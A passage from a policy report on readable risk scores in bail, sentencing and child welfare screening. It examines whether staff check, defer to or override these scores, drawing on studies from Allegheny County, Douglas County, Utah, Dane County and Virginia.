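Researchers still disagree about whether readability reduces accuracy at all. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews the dispute and cites one study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks that found a limited loss of accuracy, and another of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. The random forest's five-point lead across Jung's data sets shows that readability can reduce accuracy. But public agencies mostly predict outcomes that their records explain poorly, so there are fewer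 patterns for a complex model to pick up.

The form of a readable rule can also affect its accuracy. In New York, an earlier team reduced a regression with 7,705 variables to three signs that a stopped person carries a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. Such a score allows only a few cut-offs. At the lowest useful one, police would search over 30% of the people in the data to find about half of the weapons, and at the next they would find less than a quarter of the weapons. With one of the CORELS lists, they would find half of the weapons by searching well under 25% of the people.

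Near-ties in accuracy also limit what a caseworker can learn from a rule. Singh and Castillo collected 78 point scores with widely different weights that were about equally accurate on the training data. Two scores picked at random agreed on 91% of people, but for roughly 30% of people at least one of the 78 disagreed with the rest. A screener may read "2 points" for a factor as a measure of how dangerous that factor is, but an equally accurate rule might give it no points. Larger data sets may produce more consistent scores. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) trained RiskSLIM on five overlapping samples of a large Kentucky data set and got identical scores each time for drug and violent offences.

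### Does a simpler rule treat disadvantaged people worse?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under certain conditions any simple rule can be replaced by a more complex one that selects both more qualified people (efficiency) and more people from the disadvantaged group (equity). Many people nonetheless expect readable rules to be fairer because outsiders can inspect them.

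Suppose a training scheme ranks applicants only by whether they have a diploma. It has 20 places left for 100 applicants without a diploma, 50 from a rich district and 50 from a poor one. Of these applicants, 12 from the rich district and 8 from the poor one have strong references. Strong references predict success on the course, but the rule doesn't use them.

| How the scheme fills 20 places | Expected number with strong references | Expected number from the poor district |
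|---|---|---|
| Draws at random from all 100 | 4 | 10 |
| Takes the poor district's strong references first, then draws | About 10 | About 13 |
| Draws only from the rich district | About 5 | 0 |
| Takes everyone with strong references | 20 | 8 |

The second row beats the first on both counts, which is Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first result. The third row illustrates their second. When the scheme ignores references, an applicant's district becomes a clue to them, so an administrator who cares only about success has a reason to favour the rich district. If she could see the references, she would learn nothing more from the district. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess the missing record.

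The proof assumes that group membership makes no difference once all the other facts are known, that better qualifications are relatively more common in the advantaged group at every level, and that no two sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence. A "simple" rule must sort people into cells by fixing some facts and ignoring the rest, then give everyone in a cell the cell's average. Short decision trees do this, but weighted sums don't, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to weighted sums. The proof doesn't cover Jung's bail score, because that score gives the same 3 points to a 19-year-old with a clean record and a 60-year-old who has missed court twice.

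Advocates of readable rules have other replies. The theorem shows that some better rule exists, but that rule may not be the complex model an agency would buy. In the fourth row of the table, the most accurate choice takes fewer people from the poor district than the random draw does. The rule in the second row gets its result by treating the two districts differently, which the law might forbid if the groups were races.

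Developers can also search for fairer readable rules. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) gives a method for finding scores with smaller gaps between groups among those that are nearly equally accurate. Singh and Castillo used it to keep differences in error rates to about 5 percentage points on the 2019 releases. Even without that search, the largest gap in false alarm rates was 2.5 percentage points for their point score, compared with 11.4 for CatBoost. On the training data, though, the point score had the larger gap, so a single test year is weak evidence that it is fairer.

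Caseworkers who have read the rule can also consider facts it leaves out, such as the violent partner in the hotline example. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that judges should make more individualized decisions when important information is missing from the data. Considering missing facts helps disadvantaged people only if staff ask for them as readily in those people's cases as in others.

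### How long can a rule get before people can't use it?

Researchers measure a rule's length in different ways. Jung's five-input bail rule has 14 scored lines because each age band and type of charge needs its own line, but a user adds at most five numbers. The two-input version has seven lines and requires one addition. Singh and Castillo's score could draw on 43 inputs with weights as high as 100, and they still call it interpretable. To deal with near-ties, they give each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 rules, which would be impractical by hand.

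*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues that arithmetic with terms such as +5 and −3 could cause errors under time pressure, and prefers checklists in which every item counts the same. Rule lists need no arithmetic, but users must read them in order. One of the New York lists predicts no weapon for stops in public housing and, on the next line, a weapon for stops in Manhattan. For a stop in Manhattan public housing, an officer who read the Manhattan line first would predict a weapon when the list predicts none.

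Few studies have asked people to apply such rules themselves. Jung and colleagues ran their rules by computer, and Singh and Castillo leave tests with prison staff to future work. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites an experiment by Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020), in which military officers trained on simple decision rules were as accurate as officers trained in more complex methods. This suggests that trained staff can use short rules well, but it doesn't show whether a rule should stop at five items or fifteen. An agency could find its own limit by giving a dozen screeners the same twenty old cases and counting how often their totals agree.

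## What do caseworkers do with a bare score?

Researchers who watched staff at work, or reviewed years of their decisions, found more varied behaviour than the argument for readable rules predicts. According to that argument, screeners in Allegheny County, who have no points to add up, can only trust the score or ignore it. In practice, they often made the decision that a correct score would have supported, even when the screen showed a wrong one. Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly kept the decision they had reached before they saw the score. Staff in Polish job centres and Spanish police stations reportedly rarely changed the computer's result.

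### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

For more than a year after Allegheny launched its tool in August 2016, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. When a screener ran the tool, it looked up facts about everyone on the referral, and some of those look-ups wrongly returned zero. For example, a father with three earlier referrals could be scored as if he had none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores from corrected inputs and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most pairs matched or came close, but some were far apart. The researchers excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families who already had an open investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals, some from before the launch, on which staff had a real choice. No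 agency could ethically run this experiment on purpose, because it would have to mislead screeners about children who might be in danger.

At that time, staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a "mandatory screen-in" (a removal score of 18 or more). They investigated 66% of the referrals that the screen marked this way and overrode the mark on the other 34%. Where the correct score would not have triggered the mark, they overrode it 43% of the time.

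Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated referrals that should have carried the mandatory mark about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. But outside the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones.

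The investigators' later findings support the staff's judgment. When the county investigated families in the 11–15 band, it opened services for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others.

This doesn't prove that anyone noticed a faulty score. A screener who ignored the score and relied on the records would also agree with the correct score more often than with the faulty one, because the correct score summarises the same records. Staff did give the tool some attention, though. They investigated 58% of the referrals that qualified for the mandatory mark before the launch and 71% afterwards, while the share of all referrals they investigated stayed at about 45%.

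"Wrong" here also means only that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, which may itself be a poor guide to a particular family. This affects how to interpret the override rates. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 marks were wrong. Staff would have caught 43 of them, but to reach an overall override rate of 34%, they would also have overturned about 297 of the 900 correct marks. That is a terrible result by the net-benefit formula given earlier, but overriding a correct mark is a mistake only if the mark indicated the right decision. The score left out most of what the caller had said, so many of the 297 overrides may have been sensible.

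Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova use regression analysis in a later version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They report that staff had a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when a dismissal needed a supervisor's approval, but overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

The most likely explanation is that staff could open the records. The fault affected the tool's look-ups, but the county's data system still held the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and they wonder whether later recruits would do as well. By the summer of 2021, four of the nine screeners interviewed at the hotline had never done the job without the tool.

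Workers compensated for the fault one family at a time, but apparently nobody at the hotline traced the odd scores to the zeros that caused them. The override rates do not measure this drawback of a bare score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the screen had listed the inputs. They also warn that workers might have trusted such a list and stopped opening the original records.

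### The racial gap with and without staff

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the tool decide alone, which the county says it never does. They assumed that every referral with a score of 15 or more would be investigated, because the display changed from "medium" to "high" risk at 15. They used corrected scores and looked only at referrals where staff had a choice.

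| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool (2015–16) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical, 2016–18) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool (2016–18) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Of the thresholds from 10 to 20, 15 gives the second-largest gap between Black and white children for the tool alone, but staff decisions had a smaller gap than the tool at all of these thresholds. Compared with the years before the tool, the gap shrank by only about two points, and it did so because investigations of white children rose faster, not because the county investigated a smaller share of Black children.

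The drop from 20 points to 9 is weak evidence that staff caught the tool's errors, because almost any disagreement with the tool would narrow the gap. Staff who tossed a coin for every family would have closed it completely. The study's totals imply that staff did not go easier on Black families than on white families whom the tool had placed on the same side of the line. Among children the tool would have investigated, staff dismissed about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Among those it would have dismissed, staff investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. These figures do not prove unequal treatment, because Black children on either side of the line may have had higher scores or more serious allegations. But they make it unlikely that staff narrowed the gap mainly by picking out the Black families whom the tool had overrated.

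The workers gave Cheng and colleagues a different account. Nine of the 13 staff interviewed said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they had none. Because Black families in the county have more such history on average, giving it less weight would narrow the gap even if staff never thought about race. Five caseworkers said they did consider race, because they believed people report Black families too readily.

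Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. They add that staff were trying to do something else, such as judging whether a child was safe that day. A screener who sends help to a family with a low removal score has made an error if the goal is to predict removal, but perhaps not if the goal is to judge the child's immediate safety.

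### Guesswork about the formula

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports in more detail on the same visits to the hotline, where the researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool was about five years old by then, yet one screener had to ask the interviewer which facts it used. The county publishes documentation on its website but deliberately told staff little about the model, because administrators feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

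Staff worked out for themselves how the tool scored families. They bet on a family's score before running the tool, and talked over the scores that surprised them. In one case, a family scored 19 and a supervisor could see nothing in the allegations to justify it.

Caseworkers had good reason to override a score when they relied on a fact about the family. In one case, the tool seemed to have given a high score because the father was on the referral, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the caller was worried about a relative who was staying in the home, and the tool had no record of the visit. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker decide to dismiss a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, leaving little for an investigator to do.

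Overrides were less well founded when they rested on a theory about the formula. One caseworker believed that families on welfare scored higher than similar families with private insurance. But in November 2018 the county had replaced the first version of the tool with one that no longer used public assistance records. The belief could still be roughly right, since the tool might pick up poverty through other public records, but the caseworker had no way to find out.

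Another caseworker said that the score did not reflect the allegation, however shocking it was. That was true of the tool's first version, but according to Kawakami and colleagues, the county added broad categories such as "neglect" and "caregiver substance abuse" in 2018, after staff asked for them. A worker who did not know this might raise her estimate of the risk because of a drug allegation that was already included in the score. Readable rules should prevent this double counting, which was a risk here even for experienced staff who used the tool every day.

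One screener said she would have liked to take individual facts out of the calculation and see how the score changed.

### How Douglas County's teams explained scores away

In Douglas County, near Denver, small teams of caseworkers read each report together and decide whether to investigate. Their tool uses 460 recorded facts to predict the same outcome as Allegheny's, on the same 20-point scale. Along with the score, the screen shows the predicted removal rate at each score. When the county introduced the tool, that rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

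The county filmed some of these meetings soon after the launch. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The county had randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score. Teams with access had instructions to discuss the case first, then open the score and consider it in their final decision.

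When the score agreed with a team's decision, the team said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned such a score. A false input that pushed the score in the expected direction would have gone unnoticed.

Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and said she did not know what it meant. The same screen showed predicted removal rates, which could have given the score a meaning, and a team could have agreed to investigate above a certain rate, but nobody in the transcripts discussed the rates. Mid-range scores tended to be least helpful when teams most wanted help, because a team that had already found the evidence ambiguous would find the score ambiguous as well.

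When team members disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a fault in the tool rather than in their own decision. Some of their reasons were good. The tool did not use the current report, so it could not take into account that a mother had just injured her child. In four cases they defended a dismissal by saying that the family was already in touch with a social worker or a substance abuse counsellor. They also noticed that one score seemed to reflect old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

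Caseworkers guessed at other reasons. They attributed high scores to alcohol without knowing how much weight the tool gave it. They also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them. One caseworker explained a low score by noting that the family's only history was a drink-driving charge. Staff saw parents' criminal records on another screen during the same meeting and seem to have assumed that the tool used them too. Their three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

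Only two decisions changed. In one, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, it reconsidered some cuts it had not been able to explain. In the other, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, it contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a joint investigation. Both teams went back to evidence they already had after seeing a high score, which is arguably the best use of a bare score.

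Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations. They found no significant association, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Within the 95% margin of error, a family with a score of 20 could have about three times the odds of investigation of a family with a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence, although they come from one county in the tool's early days, and the people in them knew they were being filmed.

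### Did access to the score change decisions overall?

The filmed meetings were part of a randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analysed separately in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three, report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. This suggests that the score had a small effect, and it fits the transcripts, where both decisions that changed moved towards investigation.

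Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found a different small effect in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could display the score only in morning sessions, not in afternoon ones. With the score, teams became less likely to investigate families in the low-risk category, by 9 to 14 percentage points depending on what else the researchers adjusted for, but they did not investigate more high-risk families. The effect faded over time, even though staff opened the score more often.

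This working paper is weaker evidence than the trial, because mornings and afternoons differed in other ways. Morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same, so the raw difference is in the opposite direction to the reported effect. Data from before the launch could show whether mornings already differed. The abstract describes a design of this kind, but according to the discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that helped to develop Douglas County's tool.

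Another comparison in the paper avoids the morning problem. The display coloured each score from green to red, and the paper compares families just below and just above each colour change, whose estimated risk was almost the same. Crossing from orange to red made an investigation more likely, but most other colour changes made no difference. Douglas County's teams likewise paid most attention to scores at the extremes.

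### When is a low override rate a sign of deference?

Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner will attack her again. Staff in both systems could change the result but were reportedly reluctant to, and both systems have become standard examples of deference.

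A low override rate cannot show that caseworkers were deferring to the tool, though they may well have been. Suppose a tool gets 20 results in 1,000 wrong. A team that checks every case and corrects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, the same as a team that never opens a file and changes 20 results because clients complained loudly.

The rate is even harder to interpret because, in both systems, the computer calculates the result from answers that staff fill in. An officer who is worried about a woman can let that worry decide an unclear answer. The result then already reflects the officer's judgment, so the officer has no reason to override it. Allegheny's administrators feared something similar when they kept the formula from their screeners. If staff steer the inputs, the log records agreement with the tool even though they have in effect overridden it.

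Staff may also check a result, disagree with it and let it stand because changing it requires a written justification or a supervisor's signature. The outcome for the person concerned is then the same as if staff had deferred to the tool.

The dismissal rate depends on how researchers measure it. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that Allegheny's staff dismissed 34% of the referrals that the screen marked as mandatory. Cheng and colleagues, who used corrected scores and a longer period, report that supervisors dismissed referrals for 21% of children with that label.

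A better test compares how often staff override wrong results with how often they override correct ones. If the two rates are the same, staff are not distinguishing wrong results from correct ones, whether they change 2% of them or 40%. The fault in Allegheny's tool made a rough version of this comparison possible because someone could recalculate the scores. The low number of changes in Poland and Spain is not enough to work out either rate.

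### Timing, defaults, time and blame

No study has varied the working conditions of these offices one at a time, so any explanation of why their staff behaved differently is partly conjecture. The type of prediction does not seem to explain the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on over-reliance has mostly dealt with tasks where someone can establish the truth, such as diagnosing a cockpit fault, and that people more often distrust algorithms that forecast human behaviour. But the Polish and Spanish tools also forecast human behaviour.

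When staff see the score probably matters more. Douglas County's teams committed to a view aloud, in front of colleagues, before they opened the score, and then defended that view. This protects staff from being swayed by a bad score, but it also keeps them from learning from a good one. Cheng and colleagues describe Allegheny caseworkers who form a recommendation before running the tool, but the supervisor who makes the final decision receives the score with the report. A clerk who types in answers and then reads off a profile may never form a separate view.

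Defaults make staff more likely to follow the score. Allegheny's mandatory mark meant that staff had to do extra work to dismiss a case, and Fogliato and colleagues found slight over-reliance in just those cases. Douglas County set no default, and its teams could disregard a score of 19 without filling in a form. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a score may change little if agencies leave it optional, but that staff may follow it when it is wrong if agencies attach a rule to it. They suggest that the county investigate high-risk families unless the team gives reasons not to, which is close to what Allegheny already does.

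Checking a score takes effort, so caseworkers need time to do it. Douglas County's teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, including three on the family's history and four and a half on the new report, so several people could read the evidence before the score appeared. In earlier experiments reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people relied more on automated advice when they were under time pressure or the task was complex. On that evidence, a clerk with a queue of people waiting is more likely to accept a computed profile than a team with a case file and 15 minutes.

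Fear of blame may explain why staff treat high and low scores differently. If a team dismisses a family with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the score will be in the file. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its dismissal "because of the score". Investigating a family that turns out to be safe rarely makes the news, though it is very hard on the family. Fear of blame would explain the small rise in high-risk investigations in the Douglas County trial, but not the drop in low-risk investigations that Haim and Vaithianathan report.

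The remaining difference is how much of what staff know is missing from the result. Hotline workers had just heard or read an allegation that counted for little or nothing in the score, so they could reasonably disagree with it in almost any case. VioGén's form asks about the current incident, so the result includes some of that knowledge and staff have less to add. They may then override less often because less is missing, or because a result built from their own answers looks complete. To tell which, they would need to know how the computer used those answers.

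## What do officials do when they can read the rule?

Some agencies let staff see how a tool turns its inputs into a result. Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive a bail score whose point values are public, and many caseworkers can see the questions on the risk forms they fill in. But officials who can read the rule may not use it to check results, and checking may not improve their decisions. Few researchers have watched officials check a result, and those who measured decisions have found little sign of improvement.

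### Flags, a score and a briefing

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) compared social workers who used different kinds of tools. She interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites for about an hour each.

| Tool | What staff see | Interviews | Use at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, UK | A flag for each preset criterion a child meets | 4 | About ten months |
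| Risk score, US county | A number that teams discuss at weekly meetings | 4 | About nine months |
| Briefing, two UK sites | Two pages with a risk summary, a chronology and suggested help | 5 | Not yet in daily use |

The dashboard comes closest to a readable rule set. People wrote its criteria, which draw on records such as school attendance and free school meals, whereas the other two tools use machine learning.

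Snow also gave everyone three short scenarios. In the dashboard version of the first, an eight-year-old boy has all five risk flags, but the practitioner has met his family twice and seen nothing worrying. In the second, a girl has only two flags, but her mother sounds erratic on the phone. In the third, a six-year-old often misses school and has few flags. The week before, the practitioner had given low priority to an identical case, and that child turned out to be a victim of domestic abuse.

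Nine of the 13 practitioners combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it. Two people are counted twice because they did different things at different times. Of the four dashboard users, three combined the flags with their own judgment, including one who also deferred to them, and the fourth ignored them. Of the nine people with other tools, six combined the tool with their own judgment and four ignored it, including one who did both, and nobody deferred to it.

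The only person who deferred to a tool was using the one with the most readable criteria. She had said flags would not guide her decision, but when she heard about the boy with five flags, she said she would investigate at once, despite the two reassuring visits. Snow suspects she was being cautious rather than trusting the tool. Nobody overrode their own judgment to drop a case because of a low score, which would have been clearer evidence of deference.

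This comparison is too small to show whether readable tools cause more deference or less. The five people with briefings described what they expected to do, so the comparison is between four dashboard users and four score users, in different countries and jobs. The vignettes also varied between tools. Snow found no meaningful association between the type of tool and how people used it, and she presents the study as a way to develop theories rather than test them.

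The interviews are more useful as examples of how checking happens. The dashboard's data were often out of date, and one practitioner visited a school about a flagged child and learned that the child had died. She complained repeatedly about the old data, saw no change and stopped using the flags in her decisions. A colleague with the same dashboard made the case-level audit routine by using the flags to pick out children, then sending their names to partner organisations two weeks before a meeting so that the organisations could bring current information. She could tell roughly what to ask the school from a flag for poor attendance, but could not have done so from a bare score.

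Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgment generally understood it better than those who ignored it. They could name many of its data sources and describe its limits. But understanding varied widely among people with the same tool and training, and Snow did not think the training or the screen explained the difference. Perhaps people who find a tool useful make the effort to learn about it.

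### A bail score with public points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor score in the San Francisco case described earlier, is a stricter test, because a user can recompute it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. It estimates the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date, face a new arrest, or face a new arrest for violence. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) explains how the developers constructed it. The published points are:

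| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
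| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence of incarceration | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*A defendant with both kinds of conviction still gets only 1 point.

The first two totals convert to scores from 1 to 6, and the third to a yes-or-no flag. For a new arrest, 0 points give a score of 1, and 1 or 2 points give a 2. Each further pair of points raises the score by one, until 9 or more points give a 6. A 21-year-old who had another charge pending and recently missed one court date gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the missed date, for a total of 6 points and a score of 4. Without the pending charge, he would have 3 points and a score of 3.

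Each jurisdiction then adds its own Decision Making Framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the report given to judges in Utah shows the scores, the recommendation, the values of the nine inputs and the events in the criminal record behind those values. That is more than most risk tools offer. A judge can check every input against its source and needs only the published table to redo the sum.

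### How eight judges read it

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges to think aloud while deciding cases with invented defendants. The judges worked in districts that use the PSA, in two US states, and had been judges for an average of 16 years. Each decided four or five cases in about an hour.

The judges looked first at the charge, then scanned the risk factors for anything unusual or inconsistent, and then turned to the recommendation. One judge accepted the lowest and highest scores and went back to the individual factors only for scores of 3, 4 or 5. This is a sensible way to save time, but a false input that pushed a defendant up to a 6 would get the least attention.

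Another judge objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a young defendant with no criminal history. The judge thought the tool must be counting the current charge as new criminal activity, but the defendant's age alone adds 2 points, and 2 points make a score of 2. Anyone could have checked this against the table in a few seconds, but the judge, who used the tool regularly, had apparently never worked through the rule.

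After each decision, the researchers showed the judge an explanation of what would have changed the recommendation. For example, with one missed court date instead of two, the tool would have recommended less restrictive conditions. The judges had just done a tutorial and answered questions about such statements, but some still mistook them for new facts about the defendant. "He's only got one failure to appear," one said. "Is that what I'm looking at now?" Others were baffled to see changes that pointed in opposite directions, because they could not both be true of the same man.

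Yacoby and colleagues therefore gave the last four judges a live presentation with suggestions for using the statements, and asked them to explain the idea back. Nearly all explained it well, but they then made the same mistake as the first four. Once the researchers reminded the judges that the changes were hypothetical, all eight generally ignored them.

The researchers blame legal training, which teaches lawyers to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, not if his past had been different. The judges also had a reasonable point, since a statement about a hypothetical missed court date adds nothing to what they know about the defendant. It is useful only if the judge doubts that an input is accurate or that it still matters much.

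One judge said they might want to know what the tool would recommend without a defendant's old court absences if the defendant had since gone through treatment. The same judge said that a recommendation that jumped several steps after one small change would raise questions about the tool itself. But these answers were hypothetical. The study used invented defendants, so the judges had no court files to open or lawyers to question, and it did not test whether judges could catch a false input.

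### What changed when judges got the report

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the number was even. Assignment lasted 30 months, from 2017 to 2019. Judges could release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) divides into amounts below and above $1,000.

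The printout had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the printout did not make their cash bail decisions significantly more accurate.

In the same kind of trial in four Utah counties, the tool's report changed judges' decisions more. Imai and colleagues report on 9,855 defendants, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges there decided from files, without a hearing. When the tool recommended release without bail, judges ordered it in about 28% of cases if they had seen the report and about 20% if they had not. Even with the report, they imposed cash bail on most of these defendants. When the tool recommended against release, the report made hardly any difference.

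These disagreements could reflect mistakes or good judgment by the judges. When judges saw the report and the tool recommended release, police rearrested 11.8% of the defendants the judges released and 14.8% of those who got cash bail. The judges may have spotted some riskier people. But bail also affects who can commit a new offence, since some defendants can't pay and stay in jail. Imai and colleagues warn that the raw rates cannot show which decisions were correct.

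They also point out a limit that checking can't remove. The PSA estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but the judge needs to know how much bail would change that. Of three defendants with a score of 4, one might stay out of trouble only if he has to post bail, another might be rearrested either way, and a third might commit an offence only because bail was imposed. A judge could verify all nine inputs and redo the sum for each man without learning how bail would affect him.

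Neither trial isolates the effect of a readable rule, because judges got either the full report or no report. If the Utah judges became slightly more lenient because the report recommended it, the recommendation alone might have had the same effect. To test the argument for readable tools, a court would have to give some judges the score with its inputs and others only the score, and include some cases with a wrong input.

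### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia has used a points worksheet for sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences since the early 2000s. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The worksheet predicts whether someone will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor fills it in, adding up points for facts such as age, recent arrests and earlier convictions. The original statewide version also counted employment and marital status.

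*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the cover sheet that judges see. It shows the sentence range from the state's guidelines and, below that, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which an officer ticks if the defendant scores below the cut-off. The exact score is in the pages behind the cover sheet, and nobody recorded how many judges looked for it.

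Fewer than half of the defendants with a ticked box got the alternative, but the tick had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, whose risk was almost the same. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Virginia's rules made it easy for judges to ignore the box. Judges must write a justification if they sentence outside the guidelines, but a tick only widened the range of sentences that counted as within them. A judge could therefore pass the ordinary jail sentence without explaining why the alternative was unsuitable. Allegheny County, by contrast, required its staff to do extra work to depart from a high-risk mark.

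The departures followed a pattern. Young people reoffend more often, so the worksheet gives them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac estimate how the tool changed sentences for defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and simulate what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

| Relative increase for young defendants | What happened | With full compliance |
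|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | 12% | 53% |

These judges were lenient because they thought a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft, not because they saw an error in the tool. The defendant's age and points were correct, and young defendants were more likely to reoffend. A readable worksheet could help judges who want to make this allowance, because they can see how many points come from age and consider the score without them. We can't tell from the sentencing records whether any judge did so, because a judge who just glanced at the defendant's date of birth and decided to be lenient would have left the same record.

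Other patterns are harder to justify. In the courts that responded most to the tool, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of a change in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Prosecutors, who negotiate most sentences with the worksheet in hand, also shaped many of these decisions.

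The worksheet shifted jail and prison terms from low-scoring defendants to high-scoring ones, while the total stayed about the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the tool less over the years. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Better checking could not have helped much, because even under ideal conditions the available facts explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

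Virginia's separate worksheet for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, by raising the upper limit of the range by 50%, 100% or 300% for higher scores, yet sentences fell on average after the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made leniency politically safer for judges, since they could point to it if the defendant offended again. If so, some judges valued the worksheet as a second opinion on file, which they could use without reading the points.

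### Forms that caseworkers fill in

Virginia's judges receive a form that someone else has completed, but in child protection the person who answers the questions often also decides what to do about the family. The most common example is the Structured Decision Making risk form mentioned earlier.

In a typical version, the caseworker answers one group of questions about neglect and another about abuse. They cover matters such as earlier investigations, the number of children and a parent's drug use. Each answer carries points, and the form has two totals:

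neglect total = sum of the points for the neglect answers

abuse total = sum of the points for the abuse answers

Cut-offs turn each total into a level, from low to very high, and the family gets the higher of the two levels. Agencies usually let the worker raise this level if a supervisor agrees.

Suppose 2 to 4 points mean moderate risk on either scale, and 5 to 8 mean high risk. A family with 6 points for neglect and 3 for abuse is high-risk because of the neglect total. If the caseworker finds a 1-point mistake in the abuse answers, correcting it doesn't change the family's risk level. If she finds that 2 of the neglect points come from an investigation of another family, removing them lowers the neglect total to 4 and the risk level to moderate. A worker who knows the scoring can therefore see which answers are worth rechecking.

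A caseworker has less evidence than a judge with a court file for checking the answers that go into a risk tool. Some answers, such as the number of earlier investigations, come from the agency's records, but others record her own impression of the home and the parents.

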